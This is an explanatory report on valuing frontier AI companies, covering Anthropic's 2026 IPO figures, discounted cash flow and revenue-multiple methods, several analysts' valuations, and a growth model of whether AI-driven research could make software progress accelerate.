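# Valuing AI companies across a transition to artificial general intelligence and recursive self-improvement

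## How a company is valued from its revenue

A share is a claim on the money a company will pay its owners, so valuing the company means estimating what all those future payments are worth today. Analysts usually project the company's sales, estimate how much of them it will keep as profit, and reduce the result to account for delay and risk. This method works tolerably well for ordinary businesses, but it is harder to apply to frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (a part of Alphabet) are trying to build AI that could do most of the work people are now paid for, including the research that produces better AI. If they succeed, sales, profits, interest rates and perhaps the meaning of owning a share could all change within the years the analyst is trying to project.

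### Revenue, run rate and margin

Revenue is what customers pay a company over some period, before subtracting the company's costs. Frontier labs grow so quickly that a full year's figure is out of date by the time it appears, so they tend to quote run-rate revenue, also called annualized revenue, which is the revenue of a recent short period scaled up to a year. Martin Peers writes in *Anthropic's Revenue Growth Suggests OpenAI Is Overvalued* that it is, loosely, the last month's revenue multiplied by 12, and adds that this is not exactly what investors need to know. The figure can be far from a year's actual sales. If a company takes in $1 billion in January and its revenue grows 10% every month, its run rate in December is $34 billion, but its sales for the year are $21 billion.

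The labs also count revenue differently. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year, but notes that when a customer buys through another company's cloud platform, Anthropic records the whole price and OpenAI records only the part the platform passes on. Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* reports that OpenAI's chief revenue officer has accused Anthropic of inflating its figures, and remarks that such figures are easy to attack because they are opaque. If the platform keeps $20 of a $100 sale, the lab receives $80 under either convention, but it reports $100 of revenue under Anthropic's and $80 under OpenAI's.

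Margin is profit as a share of revenue, and it can stay negative for years while revenue grows rapidly. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about fourteen times that of a year earlier, yet the company made an operating loss of over $8 billion, even excluding one-time and non-cash charges. *The Anthropic IPO Arrives* (Damodaran, 2026) draws these figures from the prospectus for the company's share offering. Anthropic's biggest cost is compute, the computing power that trains and runs its models. Compute costs fell from more than 250% of quarterly revenue to 48%, and the company reports an operating profit in its most recent quarter. A lab's value depends heavily on the long-run ratio of compute costs to revenue.

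### Revenue multiples

When a company has no steady profit, investors often use a revenue multiple, the price of the whole company divided by its annual revenue. Investors priced Anthropic at $965 billion, which The Next Web calculated in *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* as about 22 times revenue, annualizing the $10.9 billion the company projected for the second quarter. The multiple was 19 on a hoped-for run rate of $50 billion.

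An analyst who puts a company at "about 20 times revenue" has learned only what the market pays for similar companies. Damodaran calls this pricing, as opposed to valuing. The multiple combines growth, margin and risk into one number without stating any of them. At 20 times revenue, a company with a 25% margin costs 80 times its profit. That price makes sense only if profit will be far larger, and the multiple includes no estimate of how much larger or how soon.

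### Discounted cash flow

A discounted cash flow valuation (DCF) makes those estimates explicit. OpenStax's *Dividend Discount Models (DDMs)* states the principle for shares, which is that a stock is worth the present value of all its future dividends. The present value of a payment is the amount that would grow into that payment if invested today at the discount rate, r, the yearly return investors require for waiting and bearing risk. At r = 10%, a payment of 110 next year is worth 100 today, and a payment of 100 ten years from now is worth 39.

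Nobody can forecast every year for ever. The analyst therefore projects cash for perhaps five or ten years and lets a single figure, the terminal value, stand for everything afterwards. The Little Book of Valuation's *Terminal Value* describes three ways to get it. One can estimate what the assets would fetch if the firm closed. One can apply a market multiple to final-year earnings, which is common but smuggles pricing back into the valuation. Or one can assume that cash grows at a constant rate, g, for ever. Damodaran's lecture notes rate the constant-growth approach the soundest technically, so long as the analyst can judge when the firm will reach a rate it can sustain. It gives the constant-growth formula:

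value = next year's cash ÷ (r − g)

The formula is the total of an infinite series. Next year's cash, C, is worth C ÷ (1 + r) today. Each later payment is bigger by a factor of 1 + g and loses another factor of 1 + r to discounting, so every term equals the one before it times (1 + g) ÷ (1 + r). If g is below r the terms shrink, and they add up to C ÷ (r − g). With cash of 10 next year and r at 10%:

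| Growth rate g | Value | Part of the value from cash after year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 143 | 52% |
| 8% | 500 | 83% |
| 10% | no finite answer | – |

Raising growth from 3% to 8% multiplies the value by three and a half and moves much of it into the distant future. At 8%, about 40% of the value comes from cash more than fifty years away. At 10%, growth equals the discount rate, so each year's payment is worth the same 9.09 today and the total is infinite. Above 10% the formula no longer gives the sum of the payments. At 12% it returns −500, although the payments' present value grows without limit. Malkiel and Cragg (1970) listed the infinite value among the model's drawbacks, along with the need to project growth "till Kingdom come".

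Valuers deal with this by capping g. *The Stable Growth Rate* limits g to the growth rate of the whole economy, because a firm that grew faster forever would end up larger than the economy. The cap also keeps g below r, on the argument that the riskless interest rate tends towards the economy's growth rate in the long run and r adds a premium for risk. Frontier labs show why some cap is necessary. You and Bye calculate that if AI revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the present size of the world economy in about six years, though they call this extrapolation very naive. But the cap depends on the economy's growth rate, which an AI transition might raise several times over (r might then rise too).

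Growth also costs money. A firm that earns a return R on new investment has to reinvest a fraction g ÷ R of its profit to grow at g. If profit is 10, r is still 10% and R is also 10%, growing at 3% uses 30% of the profit, leaving cash of 7 and a value of 100. Growing at 8% uses 80%, leaving cash of 2 and the same value of 100. Growth makes the owners richer only when R exceeds r. With R at 20%, the firm is worth 121 if it grows at 3% and 300 if it grows at 8%. The Little Book of Valuation concludes that the return a firm earns above its cost of capital matters more than its growth rate, and advises assuming no more than four or five percentage points of such excess return forever. Even a correct forecast of enormous growth is therefore little help in valuing an AI company until one knows whether competitors will leave it any excess return.

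### AGI, recursive self-improvement and transformative AI

Here, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people are paid for, at least as well as they do. OpenAI's charter instead defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", which isn't limited to cognitive work. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper largely from Google DeepMind, sets a lower bar, roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. An employer might not pay much for AI at that level, because the person who now does a given job is usually better at it than the median human. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects to any definition based on human performance, because people differ so much in ability, education and tools that "human-level" is not a definite standard.

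Partly for this reason, people looking at the same models disagree about whether AGI has arrived. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) cites both Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who has suggested that some current models are already a kind of AGI, and commentators who deny that anyone will ever build it. It also notes that many definitions come from the companies selling the models. The wording of a definition can shift a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor.

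Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does the research better. It need not involve a program rewriting its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) explains that the loop can run through many AI agents, human staff and data centers. A rising share of AI-written work does not by itself show that the loop sustains itself. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) found writers using "self-improvement" for things as different as a model revising its own answer and a system conducting AI research unaided. Sarma and colleagues reserve the term for systems that can automate all or nearly all of AI research and development. An investor has reason to care about the distinction because a self-sustaining loop could change how fast every later product arrives, while a model that checks its own answers is simply a better product.

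Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or bigger. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the economists Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal require it to raise growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labor and capital combined) to at least three to five times its historical average. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (2019) found people using the term for changes on the scale of electricity as well as for far more drastic ones. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) defines it by ability rather than effect, as machines that do every economically valuable task better than humans. From here on, this report uses the term in Karnofsky's sense, for AI that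 changes growth on the scale of the Industrial Revolution or more.

An AI capability can exist years before it affects the economy. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it measurably changes the economy. American factories first adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity gains appeared across the sector. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of launch. Sales of a new capability begin only with deployment, so a lab could build AGI and for a while have no additional revenue to report to shareholders.

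### Benefit, output, revenue and profit

Even a deployed technology can create a lot of value and earn its maker little. Suppose a household values a contract at $500, and an AI service drafts it for $20. Providing the draft costs the seller $15. The household gains $480, and the seller makes $5 in profit on $20 of revenue. Profit capture, the share of the value created that the maker keeps, is $5 out of $485, or about 1%.

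Gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the final goods and services a country produces, counts the $20 sale and leaves out the $480. If the household used to pay a lawyer $500 for the same contract, recorded spending falls by $480 until the household spends the savings on something else. Statisticians correct GDP for falling prices, but they can correct for this one only if they recognize the $20 draft as equivalent to the lawyer's. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in their introduction to *The Economics of Transformative AI*, summarize work by Coyle and Poquiz arguing that current statistics systematically miss free digital goods and improvements in quality. So even a correct forecast of explosive growth in output is not enough to forecast any company's profit.

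### The formula taken apart

Those steps can go into the DCF directly, by splitting each year's cash into its causes:

value = the sum, over every future year t, of (pₜ × Sₜ × kₜ × mₜ) ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

Here p is the probability that the share still pays its owner in year t, S is total spending on AI in that year, k is the fraction of that spending the company receives, and m is its margin, defined as the fraction of revenue left for shareholders after costs, taxes and reinvestment. If p is 1, k and m are constant, and S grows at a constant rate g, the sum reduces to the constant-growth formula. An analyst who includes the risk of total loss in p must leave it out of r, or the valuation will count it twice.

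The terms multiply together, as an example for a single year shows. Suppose that ten years from now the world spends $5 trillion on AI, the company takes 20% of that spending and keeps a margin of 25%, and its shareholders have an 80% chance of still being paid. The expected cash for that year is $200 billion, worth $77 billion today at r = 10%. Halving any one of these four factors halves the present value, and halving all four reduces it to less than $5 billion.

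Ordinary valuations make an assumption about each term that a transition to AGI would disturb:

| Term | Assumption at risk |
|---|---|
| Chance the share still pays (p) | Short of bankruptcy, the company, its owners and the law of property all endure. |
| Total spending on AI (S) | Customers pay out of budgets that grow with an economy expanding a few percent a year, and they spend more as they use more. |
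| Company's share (k) | A leading company keeps its lead for years, because rivals need years to catch up. |
| Margin (m) | Profit settles near that of mature technology companies, after competitors, suppliers and governments have taken their customary part. |
| Discount rate (r) | Interest rates and the reward for risk stay close to their historical levels. |

The terms may also be correlated, in which case multiplying their separate averages gives the wrong result. For example, AI spending might be $2 trillion in a future where the share is certain to pay, or $20 trillion in an equally likely future where the share has only a 10% chance of paying. Multiplying average spending of $11 trillion by the average chance of 55% gives about $6 trillion of spending that counts for the shareholder. The correct figure is $2 trillion, because spending multiplied by the chance of paying is $2 trillion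 in both futures.

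## Extending the revenue curve: how AI companies were valued in 2026

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, and investors had little history to use in valuing them. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the company's quarterly revenue had grown from $197 million to about $17 billion in seven quarters. Most analysts who valued the company extended that revenue curve in some way, and their valuations ranged from $144 billion to more than $1.6 trillion.

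### The offering and the accounts

Anthropic priced its IPO at $83 a share on November 18, above its planned range of $70 to $78 (Anthropic, 2026). When the sale closed two days later, the company and a few existing holders had sold 1.127 billion shares (Anthropic, 2026) for $93.5 billion. The IPO price valued the whole company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026). Inquisitr (2026) describes this as a fully diluted value, meaning it includes shares the company has promised but not yet issued. FutureSearch (2026) gives a value of $1.28 trillion at the close of the first day's trading, but that figure may leave out the promised shares, so it does not necessarily mean that the share price fell.

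The prospectus, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), came out on October 26, and an amendment a week later added the third quarter. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, report these figures from the amendment:

| | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
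|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | +$974 million | −$567 million |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic attributes the third-quarter loss mainly to $5 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs much more than compute under its multi-year contracts, and to $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. The adjusted margin excludes those charges and share-based pay, so it fell largely because of the expensive compute. Price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters.

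The net loss looks far worse, at $104 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of the year, but Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) traces $94 billion of it to an accounting adjustment. Investors had lent Anthropic money through notes that convert into shares. As the shares rose in value, so did the notes, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss. The same charge explains why figures for the first half differ. Damodaran gives an operating loss of over $8 billion, which seems to be the net loss of $80.7 billion minus $72 billion for the notes, whereas Anthropic reports an operating loss of $693 million.

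The $1.5 trillion price is 22 times annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. In May, when investors valued the company at $965 billion, they paid about 20.5 times a run rate that R&D World puts at $47 billion. The price then rose by 55% and annualized revenue by about 44%, so investors in November accepted a slightly higher multiple even though quarterly growth had fallen to a third of its earlier rate. Multiples at other record offerings vary too widely to help much in judging whether 22 is high. R&D World lists 4.8 for Saudi Aramco, 19.8 for Alibaba and 94.8 for SpaceX. According to a Reuters report carried by Euronext, some investors instead applied a multiple to forecast 2028 revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion. The $1.5 trillion price is about 8 times that forecast, which looks more ordinary, but a buyer at that price is paying for two years of growth that has not happened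 yet.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay for compute

Anthropic has to reserve computing power years before it knows how much its customers will use. Published totals for what it has promised to pay range from $518 billion to $900.9 billion, mainly because people counted different contracts on different dates.

The lowest figure, $518 billion, comes from a confidential draft of the prospectus that Reuters saw in September. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be canceled*, which carries the Reuters report, breaks the total into $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, $161.2 billion in equipment leases involving Broadcom, up to $84.5 billion for xAI and over $20 billion for AMD. The first four add up to $414 billion, or 80% of the total, which matches the share that Anthropic called non-cancelable or payable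 regardless of use. Anthropic can drop most of the xAI deal with 90 days' notice.

The public prospectus of October 26 left the total blank, so readers calculated their own. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, counted between $542 billion and $567 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted roughly $800 billion. Forlini also mentions up to $120.5 billion for compute from SpaceX, which owns xAI, and $125.2 billion of rent for Anthropic's own dedicated data centers. Adding these to Forlini's total gives $788 billion to $813 billion, so Mowshowitz may well have included them. Anthropic gave an official total of $895.4 billion on November 2, including contracts signed after the end of September, and raised it to $900.9 billion on November 10.

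These totals fall due over time. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months from October 2026, $451.6 billion in total by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. The first year's payments are still slightly more than Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, the commitments average about $117 billion a year. To keep compute costs at or below 48% of revenue, their share in the second quarter, Anthropic would need revenue to average about $245 billion a year over that period. Anthropic has therefore signed contracts based on its own extrapolation of revenue.

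Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so that it could still pay for compute if growth disappointed. The risk is still lopsided, because customers can leave at any time while many of the compute contracts bind Anthropic for years. Kahn (2026) emphasizes this mismatch in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

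### Damodaran's valuation, input by input

Aswath Damodaran, a valuation specialist at New York University, published a full discounted cash flow valuation two days after the prospectus appeared. *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (Damodaran, 2026) sorts the company's disclosures by the valuation input each one affects. A Chinese news report, 金融界's *幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026), lists the numbers he chose.

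Damodaran estimates how large the market for AI products and services might become and how much of it Anthropic could take, and arrives at revenue of about $1 trillion in 2036. His worst case is $200 billion and his best is $1.5 trillion. Growing from $68 billion to $1 trillion in ten years requires growth of about 31% a year. The rise in the number of customers spending over $1 million a year on Anthropic's models, from under 100 to 1,900 in a year, supports the forecast. But five customers account for a quarter of revenue, and growth slowed in the third quarter as OpenAI gained market share, compute ran short and some businesses moved to cheaper open-source models.

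**Operating margin** reaches 27.5%. Anthropic's adjusted margin in the third quarter was 15%, and without the adjustments the company lost money, so this assumption depends on costs continuing to grow more slowly than sales.

Damodaran assumes that each dollar of reinvestment supports three dollars of extra revenue, so adding about $930 billion of revenue would take some $310 billion of investment over the decade. That figure is not directly comparable with the $900.9 billion of compute commitments, because when Anthropic rents compute, the rent is a running cost that comes out of its margin. Anyone who accepts the three-to-one ratio must therefore also believe that 27.5% of revenue will be left after the rent. Damodaran notes that compute needs constant renewal, and that data centers may become more expensive even if chips get cheaper.

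**Risk.** The discount rate, which is the average return that shareholders and lenders require, is 9.74%. Damodaran worries that companies will cut their AI spending in a recession, and that Anthropic's compute commitments could push it into default. Its credit rating is BB+, one step below investment grade, but it held $114 billion in cash before the offering.

**Result.** These inputs give a value of $1.48 trillion, within 2% of the price that investors paid three weeks later.

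In a rough reconstruction, nearly three quarters of the $1.48 trillion comes from after 2036. Revenue of $1 trillion at a 27.5% margin leaves $206 billion after tax at 25%. If that profit grows at 4% a year forever and new investment earns 15%, the company must reinvest 27% of its profit, which leaves $157 billion in cash in 2037. The constant-growth formula then values the company at $2.7 trillion at the end of 2036, or about $1.1 trillion today. The tax rate, the 4% and the 15% are illustrative assumptions, not Damodaran's.

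That part is very sensitive to the inputs. With Damodaran's worst-case revenue it falls from $1.1 trillion to $0.2 trillion, and with his best case it rises to $1.6 trillion. Raising only the discount rate, to 12%, cuts it to $0.6 trillion. Small, defensible changes to the inputs would have moved the valuation hundreds of billions of dollars away from the offer price, so the close match between the two is weak evidence that either is right.

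### Working backwards from the price

Other analysts started from the price and worked out what Anthropic would have to achieve to justify it. Rolfes (2026) did this in *Anthropic*, written in June for PitchBook, which sells data on private companies. Rolfes assumed that shareholders require a return of 12% a year and that cash flow grows at 3% a year after 2030. A value of $965 billion then requires free cash flow, the cash left after costs, taxes and investment, of $120 billion to $135 billion in 2030. For example, $130 billion in 2030 grows to $134 billion in 2031. The constant-growth formula divides that by 9%, the difference between the two rates, to give a value of about $1.49 trillion in 2030, which is worth $945 billion in 2026 when discounted at 12% a year. Almost the entire price therefore depends on cash flow in 2030 and the assumption about its growth afterward.

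To convert cash flow to revenue, Rolfes assumed that a mature Anthropic keeps 30% to 35% of its revenue as free cash flow. Dividing the lower cash figure by the higher margin, and the higher figure by the lower margin, gives 2030 revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion. Reaching that from a base of $50 billion would take growth of 62% to 73% a year, which Rolfes says no software company has sustained at this scale. In Rolfes's own base case, revenue was only $250 billion to $350 billion and the company was worth $550 billion to $875 billion. By the same arithmetic, the offer price of $1.5 trillion requires roughly $540 billion to $700 billion of revenue in 2030.

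Events since June have only partly supported that analysis. Rolfes expected 2026 revenue of $35 billion to $44 billion, but Anthropic will pass $50 billion if its fourth-quarter revenue just matches the third quarter's. Rolfes also called the third quarter the real test of profitability, because a discount on compute from SpaceX was due to end in July. Anthropic's adjusted margin fell that quarter.

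New Constructs, a stock research firm, calculated how fast Anthropic's revenue would have to grow to justify the $2 trillion valuation the company was reportedly hoping for in October (Dina, 2026, *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’*). If Anthropic immediately earned an after-tax operating margin of 10% and held it for a decade, its revenue would have to grow by 1,000% in 2026, by 100% in 2027 and then by 56% a year through 2035. In 2035 it would have $3.6 trillion of revenue, about 1.4 times the present combined revenue of Microsoft, Apple, Alphabet, Amazon, Nvidia, Meta and Oracle, and $358 billion of after-tax operating profit, about twice Nvidia's.

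The $3.6 trillion revenue figure is so high largely because it assumes a low margin. At Damodaran's margin of about 21% after tax, Anthropic would need $1.7 trillion of revenue to earn the same $358 billion. That is still above Damodaran's best case, but no longer more than the combined revenue of the seven companies.

The $144 billion valuation comes from the firm's lowest scenario, in which growth slows to 20% a year from 2028, the margin climbs to 20% over ten years, and after-tax operating profit reaches $89 billion in 2035. If the two scenarios have the same growth through 2027, revenue in 2030 would be about $175 billion, within the range of $150 billion to $200 billion in Rolfes's pessimistic case. Rolfes valued that case at $180 billion to $290 billion. The two firms therefore disagree more about how likely slow growth is than about how it would affect the value.

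Even so, $144 billion is low for those inputs. At a 10% discount rate, an annual profit of $89 billion that stopped growing after 2035 would be worth around $380 billion today, so New Constructs must be deducting heavy investment or large liabilities, or demanding a much higher return. Its middle scenario, with growth of 36% a year from 2028, gives $1.1 trillion. Adding 16 percentage points to annual growth for eight years thus raises the estimate from less than the company's compute commitments to more than its May valuation.

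### Phalippou's objection

Ludovic Phalippou, a finance scholar who has written a book on valuing private companies, thinks that nobody can make such a forecast. In *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, Phalippou (2026) jokingly values the company at under $1 billion and admits to having no cash flow model behind the figure. His serious argument is that a private equity buyer has a business plan, a date for selling and a target return, and can later compare what happened with the plan, whereas someone estimating the intrinsic value of a listed company has to forecast its cash flows into the indefinite future. Phalippou allows that this may be reasonable for an electricity utility, but Anthropic's main product did not exist in its present form a few years ago, and the technical leader in its industry can change within months.

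Phalippou calculates that, at 25 times earnings, Anthropic's $1.4 trillion price implies $56 billion of annual profit, or $280 billion of revenue at a 20% net margin. Phalippou says Anthropic might achieve that or much more, but that no available evidence supports meaningful probabilities for the outcomes. It is unclear how much of the value from AI will go to chip makers, cloud providers and electricity suppliers, and high barriers to entry do not protect Anthropic from well-financed rivals already in the market.

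The $280 billion is a lower bound, because it includes no return for waiting. If Anthropic reached that revenue only in 2036 and still sold at 25 times earnings, it would be worth $1.4 trillion, the same as shareholders had paid ten years before. To earn 10% a year without dividends, they would need the company to be worth $3.6 trillion, which at the same multiple and margin means about $730 billion of revenue. That is much closer to Damodaran's forecast than Phalippou's $280 billion is.

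Even without a forecast, an investor who buys at $83 or refuses to is betting on whether revenue will reach something like $1 trillion. A discounted cash flow model at least makes that bet explicit. But Phalippou is right about the probabilities, and even next year's revenue is hard to estimate, let alone revenue in 2036. Cape Fear Advisors estimated Anthropic's revenue for the next year by extending the figures in the prospectus in two ways. Carrying the third quarter's slowdown forward gave about $82 billion, while applying the slowest of eight growth rates from the company's history gave $193 billion. If revenue then grew as fast as Alphabet's did in its best decade, someone buying at a $2 trillion valuation would earn 2.2% to 4.5% a year under the lower estimate, less than the roughly 5% on US government bonds, and 11.4% to 13.9% under the higher one.

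### How well extrapolation has done

Over the past two years, forecasters have most often underestimated AI. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of annualized revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies reached $100 billion in July, and SemiAnalysis gave about the same total that month. Todd himself had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, and they scored 94% by September.

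Forecasts of Anthropic's market value were also too low. In early April, FutureSearch's median forecast for the value after the first day of trading was $560 billion. A week later, Anthropic announced that its run rate had risen from $19 billion to $30 billion in under two months, and FutureSearch raised the median to $643 billion, with a one-in-ten chance of more than $1.04 trillion. The actual value was $1.28 trillion.

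Anyone who extended the latest growth rate would have made the opposite mistake and overestimated revenue. Anthropic had $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter, but would have had $28 billion if it had kept growing at the second quarter's pace. OpenAI's growth seemed to stop for a while. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune relayed in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). OpenAI says it is growing rapidly, and its third-quarter revenue of $10 billion was almost three times that of a year earlier. Its adjusted operating loss for the same quarter was $10.9 billion.

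Part of OpenAI's revenue curve reflected an accounting choice. In September, the press widely reported annualized revenue of $70 billion. Axios reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026) that this figure included an upward adjustment to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. An analyst who plotted the $70 billion from September and the $50 billion from November on one line would have mistaken a difference in accounting for a drop in revenue.

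Todd's scores are good evidence against assuming that growth is about to stop. They are much weaker evidence about the 2030s, which account for most of the value in these models, because the target dates of all the predictions Todd scored fell during a boom.

### The economy these valuations assume

Although the valuations differ by a factor of ten or more, their assumptions have a good deal in common:

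| Calculation | Value | Revenue path | Long-run profitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damodaran | $1.48 trillion | $1 trillion in 2036 | 27.5% operating margin |
| Rolfes, from the May price | $965 billion | $345–450 billion in 2030, then cash grows 3% a year | 30–35% free cash flow |
| New Constructs, from the reported target | $2 trillion | 56% a year from 2028 to 2035 | 10% after tax |
| New Constructs, lowest case | $144 billion | 20% a year from 2028 to 2035 | 20% after tax |
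| Phalippou, from the November price | $1.4 trillion | $280 billion, no date | 20% net margin |

In the forecasts, Anthropic grows very fast for four to ten years and then becomes an ordinary large company, with a margin like that of today's successful technology firms. Rolfes assumes an abrupt change, with revenue growing at over 60% a year up to 2030 and cash flow growing at 3% a year afterwards. The discount rates, 9.74% and 12%, are based on the returns investors require today.

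In these calculations, the economy around the company hardly changes. Damodaran's $1 trillion is less than 1% of present world output. New Constructs cites $3.6 trillion in revenue as a sign that the price is absurd. In an economy growing at 3% a year it probably is, since most of that money would have to come out of what customers now spend on other things. If AI did most of the work that people are now paid for, revenue on that scale would be unsurprising, although competition might still keep the profit small. The calculations would then also need a different long-run growth rate and discount rate. Anthropic says in the amended prospectus that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, but none of these calculations includes a year in which that happens.

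## What happens to AI progress when AI does the research

Until recently, AI progress depended on how many researchers the labs could hire and how many chips they could buy. If AI takes over the research, the supply of researchers will depend on how good the existing models are. Each improvement will add to the labor available for finding the next one, but improvements may also get harder to find. Extrapolating from research done by humans cannot show which effect is stronger.

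### The research equation

Economists often describe research with an equation that includes both effects. Let A be the quality of AI software, measured for example by how many copies of a model can run on the same chips, and let R be research effort. Then

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

where c is a constant that sets the overall speed. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice the effort makes progress twice as fast. If it is lower, researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, software that is four times as good improves half as fast for the same effort.

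While people do the research, research effort R grows about as fast as the labs expand. Progress then settles at a constant rate, equal to the growth rate of R multiplied by λ/β. If software doubles every six months, λ/β could be 2 with effort doubling every year, or 0.5 with effort doubling every three months. It is impossible to tell which from the software alone.

If AI supplies the research effort, and software that is twice as good does twice as much research, then effort R rises in proportion to software quality A. The growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress accelerates if λ/β is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

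In this example, λ is 1 and A first doubles in six months. If λ/β is 2, then β is 0.5, and each doubling of A raises the growth rate by a factor of 1.41. Each doubling therefore takes 0.71 times as long as the one before, so the second takes about 4.2 months. If λ/β is 0.5, then β is 2, and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so the second takes 12 months.

| λ/β | Successive doublings, in months | Improvement after 20 months |
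|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1, 1.5 … | about 1,800 times |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 … | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 6, 12, 24, 48, 96 … | 4.3 times |

In the top row, infinitely many doublings take a total of 6 ÷ (1 − 0.707), or about 20 months. Growth theorists call this a singularity, meaning growth that accelerates without limit in finite time. No real process reaches that point. The twentieth doubling would have to take about six hours, but training a large model takes months. Software running on a given set of chips also has some best possible efficiency, and β must rise as researchers approach it. The 20-month limit only shows that the equation stops being valid some time before then.

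Whether progress accelerates depends on λ/β, but how quickly it accelerates also depends on λ. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, the ratio is still 2, but each doubling takes 0.84 times as long as the last and the limit increases to 38 months.

### Estimates of λ/β

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes the usual way to estimate λ/β. The method is to divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Algorithmic efficiency rises when a lab needs less computing power to reach the same performance. The method works because, as explained above, the rate of progress under human researchers settles at λ/β times the growth rate of research effort.

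Computer vision has some of the best data on how research effort affects software efficiency. Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, found that training efficiency in this field doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies several statistical methods to other kinds of software too. Its estimate for chess engines, which have unusually frequent data, is slightly below 1 doubling of efficiency per doubling of research effort.

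Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* starts from the vision figure and adjusts it, partly because better algorithms make models more capable as well as cheaper. It uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6, centered on 1.2. With λ = 1, each doubling takes almost three times as long as the last at the bottom of that range, and about 0.6 times as long at the top. At the central value, progress accelerates much more gently than in the table's example, with a mathematical limit after 55 months instead of 20. The model also requires estimates of how much faster research becomes when AI first automates it, and of how far software is from its best possible efficiency.

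Two Forethought papers, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* and an earlier one by Eth and Davidson, draw heavily on estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). Those estimates come from the same line of work as Epoch AI's, so Forethought and Epoch AI are not independent sources of evidence. The data are also poor. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives ranges for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models that extend above and below 1, and describes the available measures of research inputs and outputs as very imperfect.

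Growing computing power may have pushed the estimates up. Some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Davidson gives a hypothetical example of an algorithm that multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in small runs and by 4 in runs 100,000 times larger. A lab that discovers such an algorithm and then buys many more chips will record a large gain, most of which it would have missed with a fixed number of chips.

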